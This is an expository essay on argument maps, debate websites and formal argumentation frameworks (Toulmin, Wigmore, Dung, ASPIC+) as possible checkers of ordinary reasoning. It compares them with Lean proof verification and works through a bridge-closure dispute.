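# Argument maps, debate sites and formal argumentation as ways to check reasoning

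## What a checker of reasoning would have to do

An argument map is a diagram in which boxes hold claims and lines show which claims support or oppose which. Lawyers, philosophers and planners have drawn such maps for more than a century. In recent decades programmers have built software for drawing them, websites where strangers build them together, and formal systems that compute which conclusions still hold given the objections. Much of this work rests on the hope that arguments about a crime, a policy or a medical treatment could have something like the proof checkers used in mathematics. A checker, in this sense, is a procedure that tells good reasoning from bad with less effort than redoing the work, and without trusting the author.

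### A checker that works

Mathematicians already have a checker of reasoning in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. People, and now AI models, use it to write definitions, statements and proofs precise enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians and says recent AI has made it possible for them to verify their own papers.

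To prove something in Lean, a person writes a script of fairly high-level commands. Lean turns the script into a much longer proof object, in which every step applies one of a fixed set of rules. A small program at the core of the system, the kernel, then checks that object step by step. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that the kernel is kept small so that anyone can extract the proof object and verify it without trusting the rest of the software. Logicians call this property the de Bruijn criterion. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) says its main attraction is that somebody who completely distrusts the supplied proof can write the checker.

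On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, for a long time the most prominent open question in mathematics, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, and through them the distribution of the prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that his attempts to get a readable version from Claude came to more than 250,000 pages. He instead published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean.

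No referee could have read the proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of vetted mathematics. Several checkers by different programmers had accepted the exported proof, and two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a log of the tests, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independently written kernel checked the whole export in about 28 minutes.

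Even here people have work left to do, mostly in checking that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the statement does not exclude it. Nobody could prove that version, but a subtler slip might produce a provable theorem that is not the intended one. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. A passing check also does not give the reader an understanding of the proof. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, argues that believing a theorem because Lean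 accepts it is still basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof oneself. This is a fair complaint about understanding, but it seems weaker as a complaint about checking, because the authority is a small program that a sceptic can rewrite.

### Three jobs, and why ordinary argument makes each harder

Lean's success depends on three jobs. Someone has to write the argument in a form Lean can process, Lean has to check each step, and something has to combine the results into a verdict on the whole argument. The first job takes nearly all the labour, the second is mechanical, and the third is trivial, because a proof is valid exactly when every step is.

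The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that mathematical proof is a bad model for reasoning in general. The solution to a mathematical problem may be elegant, he wrote, but as an example of argument it "could hardly be less representative". Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains Toulmin's alternative with an example in which someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked for evidence, the speaker offers a datum, that Harry was born in Bermuda. Asked how this supports the claim, the speaker gives a warrant, the rule that a man born in Bermuda will generally be British. The warrant's backing is the nationality statutes. Because the rule holds only generally, the conclusion needs a qualifier, so Harry is *presumably* British. The conclusion is also open to rebuttal, since both his parents may have been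 aliens or he may have become an American.

Harry's case already shows most of the problems a checker faces. The first is representing the argument, because people leave out the warrant and often a good deal more. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, gives the example of a critic who says that art must represent the world to appeal to a broad audience for generations, and that the painting *Blue Poles* therefore will not. The argument also needs the premise that *Blue Poles* does not represent the world, which the critic never states. Any reader can fill in that premise, but in a longer argument two careful readers may fill in the gaps differently, and the verdict may then depend on which of them drew the map.

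The premises of an ordinary argument are also open to dispute. The Riemann proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms, which its readers already accept, but an ordinary argument rests on a statistic, an expert's opinion or someone's word. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Davies and colleagues give the example of a housemate's testimony, which is enough to support the claim that there is no milk in the fridge but not the claim that there is a conspiracy of reptilian aliens.

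Judging a step is harder still, because no single list of rules covers every kind of reasoning. Toulmin compared three warrants that look alike. They let a speaker infer that an animal is a mammal because it is a whale, that a person is British because they were born in Bermuda, and that a person is Muslim because they are Saudi. The first is backed by a system of classification, the second by law and the third by statistics, so a critic would attack each in a different way. A checker also cannot reject every step that falls short of proof. The philosopher John Pollock pointed out that much reasoning that justifies its conclusion is not deductively valid. His *Defeasible Reasoning* starts with perception, where a person believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey.

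Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, which means that new information can overturn a good inference without showing that anyone reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the stock example of Tweety. Told that Tweety is a bird, one infers that Tweety flies; told next that Tweety is a penguin, one takes it back. Deductive logic never requires such a retreat, because it has a property called monotony. Writing Σ ⊢ φ for "conclusion φ follows from the premises Σ", monotony says:

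If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, for any further premises Σ′.

Because of monotony, Lean can check a proof without considering anything outside it. Once the theorem follows from the axioms, no later discovery about the world can change that. Ordinary arguments lack monotony, so a step can be good as written and still fail because of a fact that nobody entered. A checker of ordinary arguments therefore has to account for what is missing as well as what is there. This is probably the deepest difference between checking proofs and checking ordinary arguments, and better notation does not remove it.

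The checker must then judge the argument as a whole. When support comes in degrees, it can't just require every step to pass. Suppose an argument has five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Pollock instead proposed that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, which would make this argument as strong as a single step. The two methods can rank a pair of rival arguments in opposite orders.

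Arguments can also conflict. Quakers are generally pacifists and Republicans generally are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Without more information, a skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a credulous reasoner keeps both conclusions as options. Logicians have worked out both policies in detail, and which is better depends on what the conclusion is for. Classical logic doesn't help when premises contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from them.

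### Making reasoning visible and assessing it

Tools for ordinary argument serve two aims, which their makers often confuse. One is to make reasoning visible, so that others can follow it and see where they disagree, and the other is to assess whether the conclusion deserves belief. Lean assesses reasoning extremely well but, with 17 million lines, hardly makes it visible at all. Argument maps have mostly made reasoning visible while doing little to assess it.

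In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial. He used squares for testimony, circles for other facts, triangles for explanations that might undercut a piece of evidence, and arrows to join them. He wanted to "rationally determine the net persuasive effect" of a mixed mass of evidence (quoted in Leclerc, Verges and Vial, 2022), but he did not think the chart could do this. According to *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000), he held that it "need not show us what our belief ought to be", because nobody had discovered the laws of correct reasoning on such questions. It could only lay out how a person actually gets from the evidence to a conclusion.

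A Wigmore chart helps with assessment in a limited way. In a Roman example that Goodwin adapts, blood on a man's cloak is taken as evidence that he was involved in a stabbing. The person drawing the chart must write the rival explanations (he sacrificed a chicken, he had a nosebleed) on the left and whatever rules them out on the right. A triangle on the left with nothing opposite it marks an unanswered doubt, which anyone can see at a glance. The chart doesn't show whether an answer on the right is any good. Goodwin also found that the method copes badly with a rival story that explains everything at once. The hypothesis that somebody framed the accused, for example, discredits every item of testimony, so it must either be repeated all over the diagram or mostly left out.

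Modern software still leaves the user to judge the argument. Davies and colleagues, who teach with mapping programs and think highly of them, say that the software does not check whether an argument is valid. It does not even check whether the text in a box is a claim. A student who strikes out a premise can see which line of reasoning depends on it, which is useful, but the student has to decide which premise to strike out. A tidy map of a bad argument may well look more trustworthy than the prose it came from.

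Wigmore's book had almost no effect on legal practice or teaching, and later inventors mostly started from scratch. Toulmin's 1958 model was an attack on formal logic, but teachers soon used it as a technique for drawing arguments. In 1970 the planning theorists Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described issue-based information systems, which record a group's discussion as questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer. They meant these systems to make discussion visible in public planning, where the parties may not agree on what the problem is.

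Artificial intelligence research brought back the assessment of arguments. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set aside the content of arguments, considered only which arguments attack which, and defined rules for computing which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together. Around the same time, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and colleagues in Melbourne began writing programs for students, first Reason!Able and then Rationale, that put whole sentences in the boxes where earlier diagrams had used numbers and a key. Debate sites then let the public draw maps. Debategraph opened in 2008, Argüman in 2014 and Kialo, where users also vote on the claims, a few years later. By 2013 there were more than 60 systems for visualising arguments.

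### How to tell whether a checker works

A tool for checking reasoning should give verdicts that track the truth, or at least better judgment. It should take no more time and effort than people are willing to spend, and its verdicts should stay reliable even when the people writing the arguments want to win.

It is easy to underestimate how much work checking an argument takes. One law teacher reported a student's Wigmore chart that stretched for 37 feet, and Goodwin received one with 613 numbered propositions. Lean proofs are far larger, but a machine checks them, whereas a person has usually had to judge every line on a map of ordinary argument.

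The condition about winning separates a checker from a study aid. Lean's reference manual addresses this condition for proof marketplaces, prize competitions and unaligned AI. It recommends building the proof in a sealed environment, exporting it, and checking it outside, where malicious code cannot interfere. An advocate in an ordinary dispute can often win without malicious code by leaving out an awkward fact, choosing a word with two meanings or adding more claims than anyone has time to examine. An argument map can reproduce all three tactics unchanged.

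Truth is the hardest part to measure, because most real disputes have no known answer to check against. Researchers therefore compare people who used a tool with people who did not, on a reasoning test or on work scored by judges. They report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Suppose a class taught with maps averages 66 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 12, and an equally large class taught without them averages 60, with a standard deviation of 10. Cohen's d divides the six-point difference by the pooled standard deviation of both classes, √((12² + 10²)/2), or about 11.05, which gives 0.54. Glass' Δ divides it by the standard deviation of the class taught without maps, which gives 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve, a Δ of 0.60 means the average student in the mapping class scored higher than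 about 73 per cent of the other class.

Where judges do the scoring, a study also needs inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same item the same rating. Suppose two judges each mark ten arguments sound or unsound. They call the same seven sound and the same one unsound, and each calls a different one of the remaining two sound, so they agree on 80 per cent. Each judge marked eight of the ten as sound, and two people marking arguments "sound" at random at that rate would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

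When judges often disagree on scores, the noise widens the spread and shrinks the effect size, so a tool that works can look ineffective. Judges with the same training can also agree and all be wrong, so high agreement doesn't show that their scores are correct.

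## Turning prose into an argument map

Suppose a council is deciding what to do about a road bridge. An engineer argues that it should close to lorries because a gauge found dangerous cracks (A). A haulage firm objects that the gauge was out of calibration (B). The engineer replies that a second gauge gave the same reading (C). Anyone at the meeting could follow this exchange, but whoever maps it has to settle several things the speakers left open.

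### Finding the claims

Davies and colleagues give students an eight-step procedure. Students number the separate claims in a passage and find the conclusion by asking what the passage's point is. They cut filler, questions and repetition, and merge claims that make the same point. In the later steps, they place more general claims higher on the map, keep the claims in each row similarly general, supply missing premises and decide which premises work together.

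Davies and colleagues try this on the kind of letter a newspaper might print. The letter's writer argues that dogs fetch balls and cats don't, so you can play with dogs. The writer adds that you can't play with cats because they are too stuck up, and that dogs clearly make better pets. Davies and colleagues merge what look like two reasons for preferring dogs, one about dogs and one about cats, into a single claim about which animal you can play with. They put that claim under the conclusion that dogs make better pets, and put the claim about fetching beneath it, because the word "so" shows that fetching is the reason you can play with dogs. Their finished list of claims leaves out the remark that cats are stuck up, which another mapper might well have kept as a reason you can't play with them.

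Each box should hold one claim, written as a full sentence. *Argument Mapping* (2013), a rule sheet from the Dutch training company Critical Thinking Skills BV, bans reasoning inside a box, so a mapper who finds "because" in a sentence has to split it in two. Words like "because" and "so" are useful but unreliable signs of an argument. Someone who says that Sally is eating a sandwich because she was hungry is explaining what everyone can see, not arguing for a claim.

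Students find it especially hard to tell co-premises from independent reasons. Davies and colleagues use the example of a couple choosing a holiday. One of them says they should go to Rome because it is beautiful, they could visit the other's relatives there, and they really need to visit those relatives. The beauty of Rome is a reason by itself. The need to visit the relatives supports going to Rome only if the couple could visit them from there, so the mapper groups those two claims. To test whether claims belong together, the mapper removes one and checks whether the others still support the conclusion. The grouping matters when someone raises an objection, because refuting one co-premise defeats the whole reason but leaves any independent reasons intact.

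### Supplying what nobody said

Argument A has a conclusion, that the bridge should close to lorries, and one stated premise, that the gauge found dangerous cracks in it. Austhink, the Melbourne company behind the mapping program Rationale, taught that this is never enough. Its online course, ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 2*, has a Golden Rule that every simple argument has at least two co-premises, and it gives two drafting rules for finding the ones that people leave out:

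- The Rabbit Rule requires every significant term in the conclusion to appear in a premise as well, since nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat unless it was already there.
- The Holding Hands Rule requires every significant term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion to appear in another premise.

In argument A, closing to lorries appears only in the conclusion, so by the Rabbit Rule a missing premise must mention it. The gauge's finding appears only in the stated premise, so by the Holding Hands Rule a missing premise must mention that too. The quickest repair is to add "If the gauge found dangerous cracks in the bridge, the bridge should close to lorries." This satisfies both rules and makes the argument valid, but the same trick works on any argument, however bad. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, point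 out that validity therefore can't separate a faithful reconstruction from an empty one. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion.) The added sentence also runs together a question about gauges and a question about lorries. It is more useful to separate them, with each claim's co-premises indented beneath it:

- The bridge should close to lorries.
  - The bridge has dangerous cracks. (unstated)
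    - The gauge found dangerous cracks in the bridge.
    - What the gauge finds is really there. (unstated)
  - A bridge with dangerous cracks should close to lorries. (unstated)

The engineer stated only one of the four premises on this map.

The rules narrow the choice of missing premise but don't settle it, as ReasoningLab acknowledges, and a map that follows them can still set out a poor argument. The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) take the argument that schools should ban uniforms because uniforms are expensive, and supply the premise that we should ban expensive things. That premise connects every loose term, but hardly anyone believes it. The speaker may have meant only that schools shouldn't make families buy expensive clothes. A mapper who supplies the sweeping version has built a straw man, a distorted version of an argument that is easier to refute.

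Leaving the premise out is also risky, because people often don't state the weakest part of their argument. Pastor and Oostdijk discuss someone who refuses the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The argument depends on the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility, which a reader may accept without noticing.

Some philosophers think that mappers create this problem themselves. *The Problem of Missing Premises* reports Dan Levi's 1995 argument that premises seem to be missing only because analysts insist on setting arguments out as premises and conclusions. Levi has a point, since nobody at the council meeting would have thought argument A had a gap. But objection B is aimed at something the engineer took for granted, and a mapper who hasn't written it down has no box to attach B to. Austhink's *Rationale Exercises* (2007) suggest a sensible compromise, which is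 to show only the co-premises that improve or clarify the map. In practice, mappers often learn which ones those are from an objection.

### Attaching the objections

The haulage firm argues that the gauge's report of cracks is poor evidence, without denying that the gauge reported them or claiming that the bridge is sound. ReasoningLab's *Tutorial 5* calls this an inference objection, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premise, even if the premise is true. In the tutorial's example, conspiracy theorists argue that NASA must have shot the Moon landing film on Earth, because the flag moves in the film and the Moon has no air. The reply is that vibrations travelling through the pole moved the flag. This accepts both premises but rejects the unstated assumption that only air could have moved it.

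According to the tutorial, inference objections are more common than objections to stated premises, and in a finished map each inference objection becomes an objection to a co-premise. B therefore goes under "What the gauge finds is really there." In *Diagramming Objections and Rebuttals* (Woods, 2010), an objection can instead point at the arrow between premise and conclusion. The mapper then doesn't have to guess how to word the hidden premise, but the reader has to work out exactly what B denies.

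C is harder to place. The engineer doesn't dispute that the first gauge was out of calibration. C could be read as attacking the step from "out of calibration" to "wrong about the cracks", in which case it belongs under B, and if it defeats B, the first gauge counts as evidence again. Another mapper could treat C as a new reason to believe that the bridge has cracks and leave B unanswered. The first gauge would then stay discredited, and the case for cracks would depend entirely on the second. Since the engineer offered C in reply to B, it seems more natural to put C under B, so that C attacks B and B attacks A.

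C also has an unstated premise, that the second gauge doesn't share the first one's fault. If a technician set both gauges against the same faulty standard, their agreement is very weak evidence that the readings are correct.

### Toulmin's scheme and issue-based maps

The same exchange looks different in the two older notations, Toulmin's scheme and the issue-based systems of Kunz and Rittel.

| Part of the exchange | Premise-conclusion map | Toulmin's scheme | Issue-based map |
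|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge should close to lorries | Conclusion | Claim, with the qualifier "presumably" | One answer to "What should we do about the bridge?" |
| The gauge found dangerous cracks | Stated premise | Datum | Argument for that answer |
| What links the two | Unstated co-premises | Warrant, backed by the gauge's test record and the safety code | No separate place |
| B: the gauge was out of calibration | Objection to an unstated premise | Rebuttal | Argument for "no" under a new question, "Can we trust the gauge?" |
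| C: a second gauge agreed | Objection to B | No place of its own | Argument for "yes" under the same question |

Toulmin's scheme prompts the mapper to write down exceptions before anyone raises them. *Argumentation models and their use in corpus annotation practice* distinguishes models that treat an argument as a finished product from models, such as Toulmin's, that anticipate attacks. But none of the scheme's six parts is for answering a rebuttal, so the mapper has to enter the answer as another datum or start a second diagram. A premise-conclusion map allows objections to objections, to any depth.

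An issue-based map shows less about why a reason supports an answer, but it can include more answers, such as lowering the weight limit, closing one lane or ordering a new inspection before the council does anything. A premise-conclusion map has a single conclusion at the top, so a group that draws one may argue carefully about closing the bridge to lorries and never consider lowering the weight limit.

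### How far mappers agree

Researchers have tried to measure how much maps of the same text differ from one mapper to the next. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) reports a relevant experiment with 22 members of the intelligence-analysis group at MITRE, an American research corporation. Twelve read an article of about 2,000 words arguing that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper. The other ten read one of similar length arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not last ten years. The researchers had left large holes in both arguments, and had written the Saudi article so that its parts matched those in Toulmin's model. The participants rated the argument's soundness on a five-point scale, worked through a six-page tutorial, filled in a blank Toulmin template for their article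 and then rated the argument again.

Mapping helped with only one of the articles. Readers lowered their ratings of the health-care article by an average of 0.6 points after mapping it, but their ratings of the Saudi article hardly changed. Mapping may help most when the prose hides the argument's structure, but the evidence for that is weak. The study had no comparison group that only reread the article, and a second reading might reveal flaws in the argument by itself. The health-care result is also statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in just the predicted direction.

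The maps varied widely, even for the Saudi article, which was supposed to be the easy one. Its ten maps had between 1 and 22 grounds (Toulmin's data) and ran from 98 to 1,205 words. Nine of them listed at least one rebuttal, although the article contained none. People were apparently adding their own objections when they were meant to map someone else's argument. This may help them think, but it makes the map an unreliable record of the article's argument.

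Cheikes and colleagues then gave 20 of the participants someone else's map of the article they had not read, asked them to rate the argument, and then let them read the article. Participants rated the health-care argument 1.2 points less sound on the map than in prose. The researchers think this was because people found those maps hard to understand, but accept that the maps may have exposed weaknesses that the prose hid. For the Saudi article, the two ratings were about the same.

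The MITRE participants had less than half an hour of training because the researchers doubted that working analysts would tolerate more. Better evidence on trained mappers comes from computational linguists, who pay people to label arguments by hand so that software can learn from the labels. They often report Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works with any number of judges.

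*Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) used the brochures that the Swiss government sends out before national votes. Twelve students, three for each national language, labelled every passage as a claim, a premise or neither, and linked it to whatever it supported or attacked. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.548 for the labels and 0.623 for the links. All twelve gave the same label to only about 29 per cent of the passages. The brochures were easier to map than most real arguments, because the government had already sorted the reasons into for and against, and the researchers had divided up the text and supplied the main conclusion. Most of the disagreement was over whether a passage was a claim or a premise, which is less worrying than it sounds, since a statement in the middle of a chain of reasoning is both.

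Annotators agree less when they interpret a text than when they mark it up. In *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), a study of 226 Chinese essays, agreement (kappa) was 0.95 on where each unit of argument begins and ends but 0.68 on how the units relate. Four teachers who mapped 30 Dutch student essays mostly agreed less than annotators in similar earlier work, and *Annotation of a Dutch Essay Corpus with Argument Structures* attributes this partly to the essays' less rigid format. Peldszus found that experts mapped short texts very reliably, while non-experts' results depended heavily on their training and commitment.

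Unstated premises are even harder to identify. Pastor and Oostdijk's five trained annotators read 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration and judged whether each left a premise or conclusion unstated. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.516 overall and ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 between batches, mainly because different people had worked on different batches. These figures measure agreement only on whether something is missing. For agreement on what is missing, Pastor and Oostdijk cite an earlier study by Boltužić and Šnajder, in which people wrote out the missing premises in their own words and their wording overlapped by 32 per cent. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because two people can word the same premise differently, but it isn't evidence that the text determines what the missing premise is.

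People agree much more when they judge a ready-made map than when they draw their own. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), two people rated diagrams on a three-point scale. They gave identical ratings 95 per cent of the time on whether the unstated premises were adequate and 80 per cent of the time on whether the diagram grouped the premises correctly. But the average ratings were above 2.8, so nearly everything got full marks and much of this agreement could be due to chance. Pastor and Oostdijk similarly found that their checkers agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another, because the checkers could choose among existing reconstructions instead of writing their own. Pastor and Oostdijk don't treat this as evidence that the majority was right, which is probably wise, because people may accept a plausible map that they would never have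 drawn.

### The cost of a full map

Mapping is also slow and tiring. The MITRE participants took 44 minutes on average to fill in a template for an article they had read in about 20. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators annotated roughly seven or eight tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours a day "excruciating".

The Society Library, an American nonprofit, has tried to map the whole public debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, by hand. Jamie Joyce, who heads the organisation, says in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that the map holds 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence that researchers extracted from more than 5,000 sources, including seismic safety hearings, economic assessments and activists' TikToks. The work took roughly 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time researcher. That is about 82 minutes per item,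 including the time spent finding and reading the sources. The map is too large to fit on a screen all at once, and it is unfinished because the grant ran out.

### Whether real arguments fit on a map

Joyce was answering Scott Alexander's 2026 post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*. Alexander, a blogger who gives grants, always turns down projects to map arguments. He thinks that almost no real argument consists of premises from which a conclusion follows. Suppose someone opposes COVID lockdowns because they hurt the economy. Even if that is true, no conclusion follows without knowing how large the damage is, what other harms and benefits a particular lockdown would have, and how to compare them. Someone else may then say that lockdowns violate civil rights however the harms and benefits compare. Alexander accepts that adding more circles to the diagram helps a little, but he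 thinks it still makes a judgment of probability look like a deduction and trains people to look for a faulty link when the disagreement lies elsewhere.

Joyce agrees that a five-circle diagram of the lockdown debate would be absurd, but replies that a map should contain the very questions Alexander lists. Each question gets its own place, with its own evidence, objections and further questions. The links needn't be deductive. The Society Library uses more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable".

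The bridge example can test both positions, because its map includes the premise that a bridge with dangerous cracks should close to lorries, which hides the kind of weighing Alexander describes. Suppose a collapse would cost £100 million, closing the bridge to lorries for a month would cost £200,000, and closing it would remove the risk. If the chance of collapse that month is 1 in 1,000, closing the bridge avoids an expected loss of £100,000, half its cost. If the chance is 1 in 250, it avoids an expected loss of £400,000, twice its cost. The two maps would have the same boxes and lines and differ only in one number inside one box, but the council should keep the bridge open to lorries in the first case and close it in the second. A councillor who believes that nobody may knowingly expose drivers to danger would close it in both.

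Joyce is right that all of this can go on a map. That might even be the most useful thing about the map, since two councillors who were quarrelling about gauges could discover that they really disagree about the chance of collapse. But Alexander is right that drawing boxes and lines doesn't weigh the considerations. Joyce says the Society Library's software can hold the mathematics as well, but then the verdict comes from the calculation, and the map records what went into it. Breaking an argument into more questions also brings in more unstated premises, the part mappers agree on least.

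Alexander's best example is probably a panel discussion on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The panel came closest to an answer with the idea that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually have. On this account, neither group has a fact wrong or commits a fallacy. A map could show both attitudes, but it would give a reader no reason to prefer one of them. Joyce concedes that real debates often depend on how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

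Alexander also says that thinking with such diagrams makes matters far worse. His post gives no evidence for this from people who have used them, and some studies find that practice at mapping improves students' reasoning. Not every question about an argument needs weights, either. If the council only wants to know whether A survives objection B once the engineer replies with C, it can start from which arguments attack which.

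## Computing which arguments survive attack

The bridge dispute has three arguments and two attacks. The haulage firm's objection (B) attacks the engineer's argument (A), and the engineer's reply (C) attacks B. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) shows how to compute from such a list which arguments a reasoner can accept. Dung began from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The engineer spoke last, so A should stand, and Dung's definitions give the same answer. They also cover disputes in which arguments attack each other in circles and nobody has the last word.

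### Dung's frameworks

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments, where (X, Y) means that X attacks Y. For the bridge, AR = {A, B, C} and attacks = {(B, A), (C, B)}. Three definitions pick out the sets of arguments that a reasoner could sensibly hold:

- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it. {A, C} is conflict-free and {A, B} is not.
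- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. {C} defends A, because B is A's only attacker and C attacks B.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {C} and {A, C} are admissible, and so is the empty set. {A} is not, because it has no answer to B.

An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a given rule, called a semantics. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The grounded extension is more cautious. It is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework, one can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes.

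For the bridge this takes three steps:

1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers, and C is the only one.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C defeats B, which was the only threat to A.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing has changed, so the calculation stops.

A and C survive, and B does not. {A, C} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Dung proved that the three rules always give the same result when a finite framework has no loops. Most argument maps are drawn as trees, which have no loops, so the software's choice of rule doesn't change the result.

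### When arguments attack each other

The rules give different results when two arguments attack each other, as the Quaker argument (Q) and the Republican argument (R) do in the Nixon example. Both have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {Q} and {R} are each admissible, because each argument attacks its own attacker. Each set is also a preferred extension and a stable one. When there are several extensions, a credulous reasoner accepts any argument that is in at least one of them, while a skeptical reasoner accepts only arguments that are in all of them.

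Skeptical reasoning with preferred extensions can still yield more than the grounded extension. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, give an example about an animal named Cody. The first argument is that Cody can't escape by flying, because Cody doesn't fly. An objector says that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. Two people answer the objector, one saying that Cody is a rabbit and the other that Cody is a cat, and these answers also attack each other. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker. The two preferred extensions, one with the rabbit and one with the cat, both include the conclusion that Cody can't escape by flying.

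That seems right for Cody, but less so when the two answers come from witnesses who contradict each other, since the contradiction is a reason to doubt both. The philosopher John Horty reported in 2002 that most people he had shown such a case were suspicious of the conclusion. A framework can't distinguish the two cases because it contains only the attacks.

In a loop of three, X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X. Accepting X means rejecting Y, which leaves Z with no surviving attacker, but Z attacks X. No admissible set contains any of the three, so the only preferred extension is empty, and there is no stable extension. A later rule called CF2 drops the requirement that arguments defend themselves. It works through a framework in the direction of the attacks and, at each loop, picks a conflict-free set that can't be made larger, then deletes whatever that set attacks. In a loop of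 three, it picks any one argument. If all three also attack a fourth argument, the fourth is rejected whichever one CF2 picks.

### Where the attacks come from

Dung's method takes the attacks between arguments as given. Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil's ASPIC+ system works them out from what the arguments contain. The user enters premises and rules of inference. Premises are either axioms, which can't be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can. A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule supports its conclusion only presumably. ASPIC+ chains premises and rules into arguments, and any part of an argument that has its own conclusion also counts as an argument.

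The engineer's case then becomes three nested arguments:

- A1: The gauge found dangerous cracks. (ordinary premise)
- A2: The bridge has dangerous cracks. (from A1, by the defeasible rule that what the gauge finds is really there)
- A3: The bridge should close to lorries. (from A2, by the defeasible rule that bridges with dangerous cracks should close to lorries)

There are three ways to attack an argument. Undermining contradicts an ordinary premise, rebutting contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule, and undercutting denies that a defeasible rule applies in the given case. B undercuts the rule that leads from A1 to A2, so it attacks A2 and A3, which contains A2, but not A1. C undercuts B's rule, which leads from "the gauge was out of calibration" to "its reading doesn't show cracks". The user can rank arguments by strength, and an undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target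 ranks higher than the attacker. The arguments and the successful attacks form an ordinary Dung framework, from which a program computes the extensions as before.

This makes the mapper's decisions explicit, but the verdict still depends on them. Suppose the mapper decides that a reading from an uncalibrated gauge never counts as evidence, and so makes B's rule strict. ASPIC+ doesn't allow strict rules to be undercut, so C no longer attacks anything. B is accepted and A3 is rejected, unless the mapper also enters the second gauge's reading as a new reason to believe there are cracks.

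The direction of an attack can be just as uncertain. *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, by Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, discusses a case in which someone argues that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. A second argument replies that the battery is working, because somebody changed it today. A third replies that nobody changed it today, because the garage was closed. If each reply attacks only the argument before it, the case has the same shape as the bridge dispute, and the first argument stands. But "the battery isn't working" and "the battery is working" contradict each other, and without a ranking ASPIC+ can treat such attacks as mutual. The framework then has loops, and the first argument belongs to some preferred extensions but not others.

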